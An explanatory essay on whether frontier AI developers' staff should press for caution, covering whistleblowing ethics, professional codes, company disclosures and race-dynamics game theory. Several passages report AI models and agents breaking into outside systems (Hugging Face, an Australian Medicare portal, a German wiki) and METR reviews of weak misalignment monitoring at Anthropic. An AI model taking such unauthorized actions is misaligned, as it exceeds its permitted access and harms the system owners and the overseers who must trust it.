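# Whether AI developers should press harder for caution, and what discourages them

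## Who works on frontier AI and how staff can press for caution

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. These models write, program, do mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the people who build them think later models could cause a catastrophe by running cyberattacks, helping someone make a biological weapon or slipping out of human control. Pressing for caution means arguing, inside or outside the company, for safety measures, regulation, slower development or a halt. Insiders (current and former employees and executives) disagree about whether they should press harder.

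California's 2025 law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The workforce is not large. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reprints employee numbers that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on 28 July 2026: 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. LinkedIn counts are crude, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

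### The people and their contracts

Capabilities researchers make models stronger. Some work on pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Others work on post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and finish tasks, or on the computing systems that support both stages. Safety researchers study how models go wrong and how to prevent it. Their specialities include alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside it) and evaluations (testing it for dangerous abilities). Policy staff work out what the company should ask of governments and what rules it should set itself. Executives decide what to train, when to release it and how much money and computing power safety work gets.

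Job titles often hide these differences. In July 2026, staff of several companies signed a public statement asking the US government to support preparations for controlling the pace of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the signatories' names, jobs and comments. They range from chief scientists to a recruiter and an account executive. Many give their job only as "Member of Technical Staff", a title that could belong to someone who makes models stronger or someone who tries to make them safe.

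80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, called the distinction between capabilities and safety research extremely fuzzy in a 2023 review of jobs at AI labs. Aligning an existing language model, for instance, also makes it more useful. But 80,000 Hours told readers to avoid work that makes training very large models more efficient unless they felt very good about the lab, and it guessed that marketing and fundraising contribute to hype and acceleration. People who work on capabilities can also be worried about AI. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

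80,000 Hours thought that only very senior people could change many specific decisions, although a good employee might become part of an organisation's conscience. It also thought that colleagues listen more readily to criticism from a high performer. Some of the experts it consulted warned that people who work at a lab may change their minds about the danger because everyone around them thinks differently, without hearing a good argument for doing so. If so, staff may become less independent as they learn more about the company.

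Most of these people also have a financial stake in their company beyond their salaries, through equity, which is shares or similar rights received as pay. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages, so anyone who leaves early usually gives some of it up. Staff at a private company can often sell their shares only at a tender offer, an organised sale to investors.

Contracts can limit what staff say. A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to disclose the company's non-public information, so they can give an opinion but not the non-public evidence for it. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company at all, even using public facts. These limits can make their case look weak. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found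 the accusations thin and offered the signatories' agreements with their employers as one possible explanation.

### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) provides the usual terms for what dissatisfied members of an organisation can do. Exit is leaving, voice is speaking up and trying to fix the problem, and loyalty inclines people to stay and fight. Unlike exit, voice has degrees, which run "from faint grumbling to violent protest" in a passage that First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes. An AI company's employee has at least seven options, ordered roughly from those that require the least personal sacrifice to those that require the most.

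Staff can first argue internally, through a memo, a question at a staff meeting or a formal complaint. This is easy to do, but managers can listen politely and change nothing. Hirschman saw a trap in becoming the "official dissenter", a team member whose accepted role is to disagree, and City Ethics describes that trap in local government. Such a person keeps the discussion secret and follows the rules, and so gives up an insider's strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest and tell the public why. A company's safety team could drift into the same position if its objections became a routine step before every release.

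Refusing a task goes further, because the employee withholds work as well as agreement. An engineer might decline to help with a training run or to approve a test that seems too weak. This gives the manager a problem to solve, though perhaps a small one if a colleague can quickly take over.

Staff can also voice disagreement or worry outside the company through personal public statements. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, published a long essay in March 2026 on slowing AI for safety's sake, noting that he spoke only for himself. Executives make such statements too. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted in September 2026 that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

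With a joint letter, many people share the exposure, and some can sign anonymously. A letter can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing the July 2026 statement. An engineer who privately wants to slow down can learn much more about what engineers at rival companies would accept from a list of their names than from her own opinion. The drawback is that every signatory has to accept the wording.

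An employee who signs in support of a bill that their employer opposes is taking a side against the company, which may be spending money to defeat it. Signing is much less risky when the employer likes the bill.

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, which is narrower than holding a view about risk. According to the legislative summary that CalMatters publishes, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a good-faith belief that the company has broken the law, or that its activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident, of a listed kind, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. An employee who thinks the whole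 industry is moving too fast, but can't point to a particular danger or breach, would probably have nothing to report.

The last option is to resign and say why. Jacob Coxon did this when he left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Giving reasons adds voice to what would otherwise be only exit. Hirschman noticed the same combination in the hippies of the 1960s, who left ordinary society so conspicuously that their departure was closer to voice than the quiet departures of earlier emigrants.

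Hirschman also thought that voice suffers badly when the members who care most about quality leave. A lab that loses its most worried researchers is left with the less worried ones. He also distinguished leaving a private good from leaving a public one. A customer who changes brands is finished with the old brand, but a researcher who quits over the risk of a global catastrophe is still exposed to that risk, and so has a reason to keep speaking up after leaving.

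The order of these seven options is approximate. Hirschman, in a later article also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, qualified his original assumption that leaving is easy and speaking up is hard, because leaving can be hard too. A joint letter that the chief executive signs may be safer than a sharp memo to one's own manager, though much depends on what the employee is asking for.

### What "caution" can mean

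Staff who say they want more caution may want any of the following.

| Request | What it involves | Who could grant it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More testing | Checks for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, or before heavy use inside the company | One company alone |
| Disclosure | Publishing test results, safety plans and accidents | One company, or a legislature for all of them |
| Binding regulation | Legal duties, with penalties for breaking them | A legislature |
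| The ability to slow later | Ways to agree on a slowdown and check that everyone keeps to it, ready before anyone needs them | Governments and companies together |
| Slowing now | Slower development starting today | One company, which may fall behind, or all of them by agreement |
| A pause or ban | A halt to some or all frontier development, for a time or until stated conditions hold | Governments, probably of several countries |

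SB 53 covers parts of the first three rows. According to the text in AGORA, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. None of these duties limits how fast a company can train its next model.

People can support one measure on the list without supporting the next. The July 2026 statement asked only for the tools to control the speed of AI development, which need not mean stopping it. The comments in akrolsmir's copy show that its supporters wanted different things. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more transparency about training and about how companies use their models internally. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace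 was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". That fits Hadfield's view, but it fits less well with that of Clyde, who could see no good path without a slowdown soon.

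People can have good reasons for stopping partway down the list. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, strongly favours what he calls "building the brakes", so that the world could slow AI if the evidence called for it. He is more hesitant about actual international schemes for using them. Many would concentrate control of AI, and a badly designed one could give authoritarian governments an advantage. An indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development could also prevent the safety research that the extra time was meant for. He also distinguishes restraint by one company from restraint by all of them. A company that is ahead can use its lead for safety work, but the lead may be short, and a company that drops out leaves the others racing. An employee might therefore reasonably support a halt for all companies while opposing one at her company alone.

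"Pressing more strongly" can mean pushing harder for the same request or asking for a bigger change, so the phrase is ambiguous unless the request is specified. An employee who writes a memo about a missing test and later resigns over it has pushed harder without asking for anything new. One who used to want disclosure and now mentions over lunch that he would support a ban is asking for far more, but with little pressure.

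### Risk, duty and effect

Disputes about whether insiders should speak often mix up whether the risk is serious, whether insiders have a duty to say so, and whether saying so does any good. These questions can have different answers. Carlsmith thinks the danger of losing control of AI deserves serious effort, but he sees the hard questions as whether restraint is feasible and whether the available versions of it would help. He is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, the part he finds most promising. 80,000 Hours also took the risk seriously, but warned that someone who argues for caution badly may leave colleagues thinking that the case for it is weak. On that view, an employee could be right about the danger and still do harm by speaking.

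A long list of signatures shows that many staff are worried. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because people who already fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. It also provides very little evidence about whether a government will act.

An insider's duty to act need not depend on being sure of the danger or expecting to succeed. Wolfe argued for transparency because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about AI without information. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could accept that and conclude that insiders owe outsiders the facts. One reason Carlsmith lists for dropping out of the race is a refusal to be the one who destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do it anyway. A person who reasons this way has grounds to stop, and perhaps to say why, without expecting to change the outcome.

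## The case that developers have a special duty to press for caution

Almost everyone has some duty to warn others of a serious danger when the warning costs little. A passer-by who smells gas should call someone. The argument for a special duty is that people who develop frontier AI owe more than this, because of five facts about their position:

1. **Knowledge:** they know things about the danger that outsiders do not.
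2. **Contribution:** their work helps to create it.
3. **Influence:** they can affect how their company, and perhaps the government, handles it.
4. **Profit:** they gain from the work, while people who never agreed to the risk bear much of it.
5. **Reliance:** the public and officials depend on them for information they can't get elsewhere.

These facts create a duty only if we add a moral principle, roughly that people in such a position should help protect others from serious harm when the sacrifice required of them is reasonable. The danger must also be serious, and some insiders dispute that it is.

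Developers' knowledge supports a duty to speak, because if only they can see a risk, nobody else can report it. That knowledge gives them no reason to stop working, and an outside auditor who had seen the same test results would have the same duty to speak, even if they had built nothing.

Developers' contribution to a risk, on its own, supports only a duty to stop contributing. Most people accept a stronger obligation not to cause harm than to prevent harm by others, and a developer can stop without speaking out, much as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the atomic bomb project in 1944. Their contribution supports a duty to speak out only if their work remains dangerous after they leave. A researcher who resigns can't remove her training methods from the next model, so she may owe a warning as a kind of repair.

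The more influence someone has, the stronger the case for speaking up or doing whatever else would work. A chief scientist has a lot of influence, while a new engineer has little except as one of many signatories. Influence can also be a reason not to quit, since some staff believe they do more good by staying and keeping it.

Profit is a poor basis for a duty to speak. Someone who gains by exposing strangers to danger may have to give up the gain or stop the work, but an unpaid volunteer who knew the same facts would have just as much reason to report them. Profit does affect how far listeners should trust insiders. If someone holds millions in company shares, listeners should give less weight to their reassurances and more to their warnings than they otherwise would.

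Developers have a reason to speak up when people rely on their company's word, because silence can mislead those people. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a list of complaints about Anthropic that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published in October 2026, along with the company's answer. One complaint concerned a letter to Congress about incidents in which the company's model, Claude, had broken into outside systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. Members of Congress could hardly check such a claim without the company's records. The duty to correct it falls mainly on the people who wrote it, approved it or knew enough to see the problem.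 An engineer who has never told the public anything has a weaker duty of this kind.

The "special" duty is best understood as an unusually strong version of one that engineers already have, because all five premises also hold for an ordinary engineer. A bridge designer knows about the bridge's weak joint, helped create it, can complain about it and draws a salary, and drivers trust her work. The AI developer's duty is stronger because bridges have inspectors, detailed standards and a long record of past failures, while a frontier model has a few outside reviewers who depend on the company for access. The danger from a bridge is also mostly limited to the people near it.

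### What insiders know that outsiders do not

The best evidence on this comes from 2026, when outside reviewers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, could compare what Anthropic published about its models' risks with what it kept back. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of a report that the company issued in August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version could have reached the right overall verdict while trusting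 the monitoring too much.

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. The reviewers had the private report and a great deal of other internal data. They agreed again that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also used non-public material and found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

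A developer's private and public assessments could differ more in confidence than in substance. Anthropic wrote in public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. The two statements hardly conflict, but readers of the public one would not have known how close to a factor of 2 the company thought it might be.

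METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Employees who have seen that evidence know things that even a careful reader of METR's work does not.

Insiders may also be the first to hear about accidents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company said the exposed material was aggregate data and file names, with no patient records, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's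 breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. These dates don't establish when OpenAI's staff found out, so they may not have known about the breach for some of those twelve weeks. Nolan (2026) describes a clearer case. OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks.

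But companies also miss things that their own models do. An OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet, and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, including one or more that recorded a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while preparing files for METR. A security blogger's guide to the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also describes an eleven-month gap in the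 company's classifiers, or automated filters, that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

Employees can also misjudge what they see every day. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. Most of its team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Personal productivity differs from model progress, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a researcher's sense of speed as a measurement.

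The premise that developers know more than outsiders is strong for incidents, unreleased models and weak safeguards. It is much weaker for whether AI will end in catastrophe, which also depends on governments, rival companies and systems that nobody has built yet. Within a company, only particular teams have this knowledge, so someone who sells subscriptions for a frontier company may well know less about its models than an outside reviewer at METR does.

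### When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is required

A duty to speak leaves open how much evidence a person needs, and whether she may break a confidence. The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard answer around 1980, in work that discussed the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, an employee may blow the whistle if:

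- the company, through its product or policy, will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
- she has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern known; and
- her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She is obliged to do so only if two further conditions hold:

- she has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right; and
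- she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, with a chance of success that is worth the risk to her.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis argued that this kind of theory fits the facts badly. Whistleblowers usually suffer for what they do, so it is odd to describe them as doing the minimum that decency requires. Some reveal wrongs that threaten no one physically, and many fail to prevent the harm they reveal. For example, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, testified after it exploded.

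Davis therefore based the duty on complicity. Under his theory, people must reveal what they learned through their work for a legitimate organisation that they joined voluntarily. The duty applies if they believe, correctly and with justification, that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak out. They need neither documents that would convince a stranger nor a good chance of success.

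De George's supporters can answer the *Challenger* example by pointing out that evidence about one accident can help prevent the next. His theory also seems to better explain why people feel more pressure to speak when they might save someone, but Davis's better explains why an engineer who worked on the product should feel more of that pressure than a neighbour who happened to hear about it.

### A researcher with no incriminating document

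Suppose a pretraining researcher thinks there is a one in ten chance that her company's models will cause a catastrophe within a few years. She has watched the models improve and thinks the safety tests are weak. The company has broken no law that she knows of, and no memo shows managers hiding anything.

By De George's standard, she may go public only after she has raised her concern with her manager and then with the company's leadership. Even then, her case may not meet his requirement of harm, because he wrote about harm that a product *will* do, and she thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen. She has no obligation under his standard to go public, because she can't document the danger and has little reason to think that her disclosure would change anything.

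Davis's theory doesn't require a document, but it does require the company to be doing something wrong, not merely dangerous. If exposing billions of people to a one in ten chance of catastrophe without their consent is a serious wrong, and the employee's estimate is reasonable, then she must speak. If only the catastrophe would be wrong, she can't know whether she has a duty until it is too late. The first view is more plausible at one in ten, since a drunk driver wrongs even the pedestrians he misses. It becomes less plausible as the probability falls and the benefits to the people at risk grow.

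Davis would require her to reveal only things she learned at work, so repeating general arguments about superhuman AI would not be enough. She also couldn't escape the duty by resigning quietly if the company went on using her methods. The problem for his theory is that a public statement wouldn't remove those methods from the model either, so it isn't obvious why speaking should end her complicity. Perhaps the best answer is that she would at least no longer be helping the company keep people uninformed.

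Both philosophers were writing mainly about facts that an organisation wants to hide. If the researcher only gives her opinion, she breaks no confidence and probably does the company less damage, so it seems too strict to make her exhaust every internal channel first. She could also describe the weak tests in an internal memo, which would start building the written evidence that De George's stricter standard requires and would show whether anyone acted on it.

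### What professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code obliges members to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". It adds that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act, but that capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm. The code also calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. A system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, "or it should not be deployed". This provision could cover every frontier model, although it applies to deployment and not training.

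The US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". But in a 1982 case that did not involve public safety, the society's ethics board decided that a defence company engineer who had complained of waste had a right, but no obligation, to take the matter further.

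Under either code, the pretraining researcher would have to report the weak tests inside the company, even without proof of wrongdoing. The ACM code leaves her more room to judge whether to go outside the company. The NSPE's rule is firmer once a manager has overruled her on a matter of safety, but it depends on there being an appropriate authority to notify, and for many worries about AI it is hard to say who that would be.

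In practice neither code binds her. ACM membership is voluntary, and the society's severest penalty is expulsion, which wouldn't stop her working. NSPE membership is voluntary too, but state boards license many engineers and can revoke the licences they need to practise. No board licenses people to train AI models. The US council that sets engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. Licensing also gives engineers a defence that AI researchers lack. A structural engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe design can tell her manager that she would lose her licence, while an AI researcher can cite only her own judgment.

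### Objections and replies

Many people who do risky work reason that someone else would do it if they refused. When a researcher refuses, her company loses only the difference between the progress she would have made and the progress her replacement makes. If the replacement makes 90% as much, the company loses a tenth of her work. But a company can replace a researcher more easily than the industry can. If the company hires her replacement from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, so the industry may still lose most of a researcher's work unless high pay draws in someone new.

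The objection that developers are replaceable also applies mainly to a duty to stop working. A replacement can take over a developer's code without sharing her worries or having seen what she saw, so he may not give the same warning. Few people would excuse a getaway driver because someone else would have driven, and on Davis's theory a developer can likewise be complicit even if another person was ready to do the work.

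Companies use a more ambitious version of the same argument. In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier. His examples of costly choices included support for California's SB 53 and strong safeguards against biological misuse. Calvin's list included the company's decision to drop its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility. If he is right, a worried person can have good reason to work at Anthropic, but it doesn't follow that she should keep quiet there, because a company that wants to set an example needs people who will point out its bad decisions.

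Loyalty and confidentiality are more serious objections, because employees have made promises that their colleagues depend on. But internal criticism can be a form of loyalty, especially at a company that describes safety as its purpose. Leaking documents is harder to justify. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that the details could show other labs how to go faster. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but it could still be correct. An employee who leaked the evidence to prove that AI progress was speeding up might speed it up further. She would do better to take the evidence to a regulator or an outside reviewer who can keep it secret, and tell the public only what people need to know to understand the danger.

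Some critics object that engineers have no authority to decide how much risk society should accept. Nobody elected them, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make them experts on how to weigh cancer treatments against a small chance of disaster. This is a good argument against letting a group of researchers settle the matter by sabotage. It is a much weaker argument against telling people the facts, since silence leaves the decision with company executives, who weren't elected either. State secrets raise a similar problem. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls unauthorised disclosures of classified information "political vigilantism" because they cross the boundaries around state secrets to challenge the use of power. She thinks they can still be justified if the whistleblower acts within suitable limits and reveals something that the public ought to know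 and deliberate about. Company secrets have less democratic authority behind them than state secrets do, so revealing information of that kind about a company should be easier to justify. Insiders can also partly answer the objection by separating what they have observed from what they want the government to do.

De George holds that insiders have to go public only when they have evidence of a serious and likely danger, and few could show that a catastrophe is likely. Yet engineers in other fields act on dangers that are very unlikely. Aviation regulators generally want failures that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and an engineer who put the chance of losing a wing at one in a hundred would not wait for more certainty before acting. The comparison is limited because aircraft engineers can test parts and count past failures, while an AI researcher's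 estimate of "one in ten" may be little more than a feeling. Repeated false alarms would also make people stop listening. The right response is to report the uncertainty along with the warning, as METR did when it gave a best estimate of the speed-up and said how far off it might be.

Caution can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. If the feared catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a year's delay would save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million, the delay would have to lower the probability by 60 percentage points. These figures are illustrative and leave out future generations, but whether a delay is worthwhile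 depends heavily on the sort of disaster an insider expects. The extra year also might not make AI safer if the delay stopped safety research too. The objection is strong against a careless demand for a pause, but weak against better testing or the prompt disclosure of accidents, which need not delay anything by much.

### If the insider thinks the risk is small

If a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, her contribution to that risk gives her almost no reason to stop work. On the figures above, entirely eliminating that chance of losing 8 billion people would save 8,000 lives on average, far fewer than the 6 million that would be lost through a year's delay. She would therefore be right to oppose a pause.

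Her duties about information change much less. Outsiders still need to know if a model broke into a government website, or if a safety filter failed for months. She also shouldn't let her company claim more certainty than its evidence supports. She can be fairly calm about current models and still press hard for better tests. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, took much the same position in October. They thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

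She may even have a duty to argue against her more worried colleagues. If she has good evidence that their fears are exaggerated and that the restrictions they want would lead to deaths, her knowledge and the public's reliance on people like her are reasons to say so. She should also tell her listeners about her shares, because they give her a motive to conclude that the risk is small, even though they don't make her wrong.

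## How competition between companies discourages caution

Executives who agree with their most worried staff may still refuse to slow down. A company that slows alone bears all the losses, while its rivals may go on creating most of the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American developers increasingly accept that AI may have to slow soon, but think no lab can risk going first. Staff gave "intense competitive pressure" as the reason in their July 2026 statement.

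### What a company loses by slowing alone

If a company releases its next model six months late, some customers will buy whatever its rivals released in the meantime. Frontier companies also have to keep raising money, because they spend heavily on chips and data centres long before the resulting models earn anything, and investors may leave for a company that is still growing. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models can move to a rival and take their expertise with them.

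A company that falls behind may also lose influence over standards, which was Amodei's reason for staying at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this argument to pauses. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

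How much a slowdown hurts a company depends on how long it lasts, and a leading company can survive a short one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that an upcoming model had dangerous hacking ability. It said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have hurt it more than the delay, so its decision is weak evidence that a company would wait a year to protect strangers.

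Competition can reward some kinds of caution. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" with its first safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Competition does more to discourage precautions that are expensive and that customers can't see.

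### Two companies and two games

Suppose companies A and B can each race or slow down. Leaving catastrophes aside, each earns 10 if both make the same choice. If only one races, it earns 16 and the other earns 2. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both slow down, 20% if only one races, and 25% if both race.

If each company would lose 20 in a catastrophe, a company that races alone has an expected payoff of 16 − 0.2 × 20 = 12. The table gives the expected payoffs for losses of 20 and 40, with A's payoff first in each cell.

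| Cost of a catastrophe to each company | A's choice | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | A slows | 10, 10 | −2, 12 |
| 20 | A races | 12, −2 | 5, 5 |
| 40 | A slows | 10, 10 | −6, 8 |
| 40 | A races | 8, −6 | 0, 0 |

When the cost is 20, A and B face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B slows, and 5 instead of −2 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 5 each, although they would get 10 each if both slowed.

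When the cost is 40, A prefers to slow if B slows (10 against 8), but still prefers to race if B races (0 against −6). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both companies would be happy to slow together, but either may race because it doesn't trust the other to slow. Researchers use both this game and the prisoner's dilemma to describe AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

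Insiders' statements can change the outcome of the assurance game by changing what each company believes about the other. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will slow. A expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 from slowing and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from racing, so it races. If hundreds of B's researchers then sign a letter in favour of slowing, A might raise its estimate to 80%. It now expects 6.8 from slowing and 6.4 from racing, so it slows. Slowing is the better choice for A whenever its estimate is above 75%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the letter would not change A's decision, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow.

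A promise from company B's chief executive to slow down is weak evidence that B will do so. Even if B secretly plans to race, it gets 8 instead of 0 when A slows, so it has a reason to make the promise anyway. A letter from B's staff is somewhat better evidence if signing could hurt their careers, though they don't decide what B does.

To change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, insiders have to change the payoffs. They could persuade their leaders that a catastrophe would be worse than the leaders had assumed, since in this example the game becomes an assurance game once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 30. They could also make racing less attractive by refusing to work on it or by persuading a legislature to penalise it. An employee who wants a slowdown may therefore need to show that the danger is serious and that staff at rival companies would also welcome a slowdown.

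The cost in the table is the cost to the company. Bankruptcy limits that cost to everything the company has, even if the rest of the world loses far more. So two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma over a catastrophe that almost everyone else would pay a great deal to avoid.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Most formal work on this problem builds on a model that predates ChatGPT by nine years. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these variables:

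- **Capability (*c*)** is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety (*s*)** runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and each team chooses its own.
- **Enmity (*e*)** measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is its skill and *s* is its level of precaution, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works and 0 if there is a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can make up for poor skill by taking fewer precautions.

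In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team's expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own safety level, so the gain equals the loss and *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

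More teams therefore mean less safety. The formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derived give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60% in the table to 20%. Adding teams generally increases the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the probability of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This happens because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

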